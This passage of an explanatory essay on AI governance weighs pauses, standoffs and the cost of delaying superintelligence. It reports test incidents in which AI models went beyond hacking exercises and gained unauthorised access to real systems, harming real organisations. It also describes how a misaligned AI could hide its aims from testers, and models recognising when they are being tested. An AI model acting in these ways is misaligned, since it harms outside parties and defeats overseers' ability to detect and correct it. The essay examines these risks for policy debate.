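Verified limits would address both main dangers for as long as they held, since a superintelligence that nobody builds can't escape control or help anyone conquer others. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could control compute well enough to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, and potentially for quite a bit longer, but he doubts it could do so for decades. To be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need a system of surveillance that he finds much more frightening than chip inspections. The people running that system might be able to use it to seize power.

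Someone would also have to decide when AI was safe enough for the next step. Carlsmith calls this "greenlighting". He expects it to work best in stages, with a new decision before each more capable generation of AI, rather than as one long pause followed by a final approval. Within a country, the process could resemble drug approval, with companies submitting evidence to a regulator that isn't competing to build AI itself.

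The United States and China have no such neutral regulator. Evidence that an American system was safe would include details of how it worked, so seeking approval would raise the same fear of spying as admitting inspectors. States could avoid the problem by sharing their methods openly, as Plan A proposes, but the leading country would give up much of its advantage.

The decision also needs to be legitimate because people have different interests in its timing. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from early superintelligence, and that the old and sick have less time to wait for it than healthy young people do. Engineers can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to say whose interests should count for more. The jointly supervised recursion that MAIM's proponents foresee would need a process for settling that question, as well as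 AI safe enough for the process to approve.

### Why time alone is not enough

One of Plan A's authors argues that the amount of safety work done on the relevant systems matters more than the number of years spent waiting. Making alignment good enough might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, so capable AI would have to do much of the work. Researchers also need to study the right kind of AI. If they had paused for a long time before the Transformer was invented, they might have had to throw out most of what they learned. And developers need to be free to choose safer designs that use more compute, which is hard in a race.

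A slowdown in which AI speeds up research could produce more useful work than a longer pause without AI's help, as some invented figures illustrate. If people spend a ten-year pause studying old systems without AI, and a fifth of what they learn applies to superintelligence, they gain the equivalent of two years of useful research. If AI makes research ten times as fast during a five-year slowdown, and half the results apply, they gain the equivalent of 25 years.

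The same author puts the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% after a crude one and 95% after a well-run one. On these estimates, ten years of delay adds 30 percentage points, and using those years well adds another 45. The estimates are the personal judgements of someone who helped to write the plan.

Kokotajlo is less hopeful about the plan. According to a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. He compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he thinks every alternative is worse. That leaves at most an 85% chance of a great future, compared with his co-author's estimate of 95%, so the two differ about threefold on how likely the plan is to fail. Part of the gap may come from the co-author's assumption that governments carry out the plan well.

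Kokotajlo also explains why a few months would probably not be enough. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could hide its aims until nobody could stop it, so developers cannot count on finding every fault by testing. They may have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs with a different design. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. A few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers of human ability, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person.

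A standoff alone gives researchers little besides time. Companies that expected sabotage would spend money and staff on repairs and security. They would keep their methods secret, including safety methods that others could use. Neither government would want to adopt a safer design that took ten times the compute unless its rival did the same.

During the standoff, people could continue to direct AI systems in alignment research. But companies could use the same systems to make AI more capable, and would have a commercial reason to. Plan A's co-author suggests large subsidies for alignment research, because companies that must publish their results have little reason to pay for work that competitors can copy. Governments could offer these subsidies without waiting for a treaty.

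### How far had alignment come by late 2026?

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He used a chart by his colleague Chris Olah that compares how hard AI safety might be to the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the mathematical problem P versus NP. Engineers improved steam engines by learning from boilers that burst, Apollo took most of a decade and an enormous organised effort, and P versus NP has remained unsolved for more than half a century. Nobody knows which comparison is closest, and how long a standoff needs to last depends on the answer.

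Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they probably could not do much harm unseen. Anthropic also thought it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as the models grew.

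Researchers at METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

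Reassurance that depends on models being weak will not last as they improve. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An intelligence recursion would remove the limits on capability that led METR to call the risk low.

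AI models have also behaved alarmingly in tests. Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

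*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during hacking tests that an outside partner had connected to the internet by mistake. A much wider search that followed was more reassuring. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, though its first, smaller search had missed one of the four.

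Misbehaviour this serious therefore seems rare overall, but it occurred in about a fifth of runs in one demanding test. None of these incidents was an attempt to take over the world, so they do not measure the chance that a superintelligence would escape control. They do show that developers cannot yet rely on a capable model to stay within its task when the usual safeguards are off. Alignment researchers would need that reliability to hand their work to AI.

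In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says that researchers lack even a settled way to measure whether more powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks the industry will probably need shared safety standards enforced across borders, but that it lacks the common evidence to begin discussing them. An international regulator set up in December 2026 would have had no accepted test to apply. During a standoff, researchers would have to invent such tests, convince rival governments that the tests work, and repeat them on several generations of AI.

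### Would an indefinite halt be safer?

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. It argues that such a system would very likely pursue its own goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. On this view, it makes no sense to set a date for ending the standoff.

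MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent, so that researchers smarter than today's geniuses could work on alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. New techniques would have to work, and the people they produced would still think at the speed of a biological brain. Computer copies of human brains could work much faster, but he thinks they are quite far away and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on them.

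Carlsmith's main objection is that a halt would probably end before anyone was ready, because the pressures that weaken a standoff would also weaken a halt. If so, he thinks researchers should spend the halt learning to align real AI systems. He also thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

A supporter of the halt can answer that even a temporary one is worth having if the alternative is nearly certain extinction. At the 6.9% breakdown rate used earlier, a halt would last more than 14 years on average. Plan A is also closer to MIRI's position than it looks, because it would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Kokotajlo and MIRI still disagree about what developers should do while they wait. Kokotajlo would let them build more capable AI in careful steps and use it for safety research. MIRI fears that one of those steps would cause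 human extinction.

### What does delay cost?

Bostrom counts the people who die in the meantime. About 170,000 die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Suppose it would raise people's average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice were between building it now and never building it, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, then building it now increases life expectancy when

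(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom does not call such a risk acceptable, since people could also wait until superintelligence was safer. In his simplest model of waiting, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the chance of disaster today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. He sets these at 2.5% and about 0.07%. The table gives the best delay for several cases, with each year's fall in risk measured as a share of the risk that remains.

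| Chance of disaster today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

With a 50% risk and very slow safety progress, the optimal policy in the model is not to delay, because people would die during the wait and the risk would barely fall.

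In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system they can study, so the best pause comes late and often lasts months or a few years. He and Plan A's co-author agree that time is most valuable when researchers can work on the AI that matters, though they disagree about how much time to take. This is a problem for any standoff with an early red line, because the further from superintelligence states stop, the less their researchers can learn about it.

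These models consider only people alive today, and Bostrom draws no policy conclusions from them. Carlsmith would give a lot of weight to future generations, whose existence depends on avoiding extinction. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. On that basis, delay is worthwhile as long as each year cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Counting the deaths of people alive today raises that threshold, but it stays below one percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

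Carlsmith also suspects that Bostrom's death rate is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. With that rate in the formula, the nine-year delay in the table becomes 20 years. The lower rate suits a short delay better than a long one, since the people now alive will become more likely to die as they age.

A standoff would have to meet a higher standard than the peaceful pause in these models. If it added a 0.5% yearly chance of a war from which civilization never recovered, safety research would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.6 percentage points a year to make up for it. Bostrom also worries that a tightly enforced ban might become permanent by habit, because the people in charge would always tend to be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

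### Is there an acute risk period at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, doubt that superintelligence will suddenly transform the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to have its largest effects over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into useful products, and people and institutions must change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Adoption is even slower in fields where mistakes can kill, such as medicine.

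Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI can do from the power it has. They argue that people can limit a capable system's access, monitor it and require human approval for important actions, without first solving alignment. If this is right, no state will suddenly gain a lead that others can't close, and governments that threatened each other's data centres would be risking war to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse, and they warn that trying to keep AI in a few hands would make it more fragile.

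The best reply is that a recursion does not require wide adoption. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. METR found that Anthropic may already have crossed a warning threshold for automated research of this kind. A government could likewise deploy a new weapon long before most of the economy had adopted the AI that designed it.

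Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research has bottlenecks too, including the compute and time experiments need. They could also point out that the British testers had left a model connected to the internet without its usual safeguards, a mistake that ordinary precautions would have prevented. But a state racing for superintelligence might neglect those precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing about the wider economy than about the few laboratories that MAIM's supporters want to deter. AI could transform research inside those laboratories while daily life changed slowly, and governments would then have to persuade voters to make sacrifices to address a danger few of them could see.
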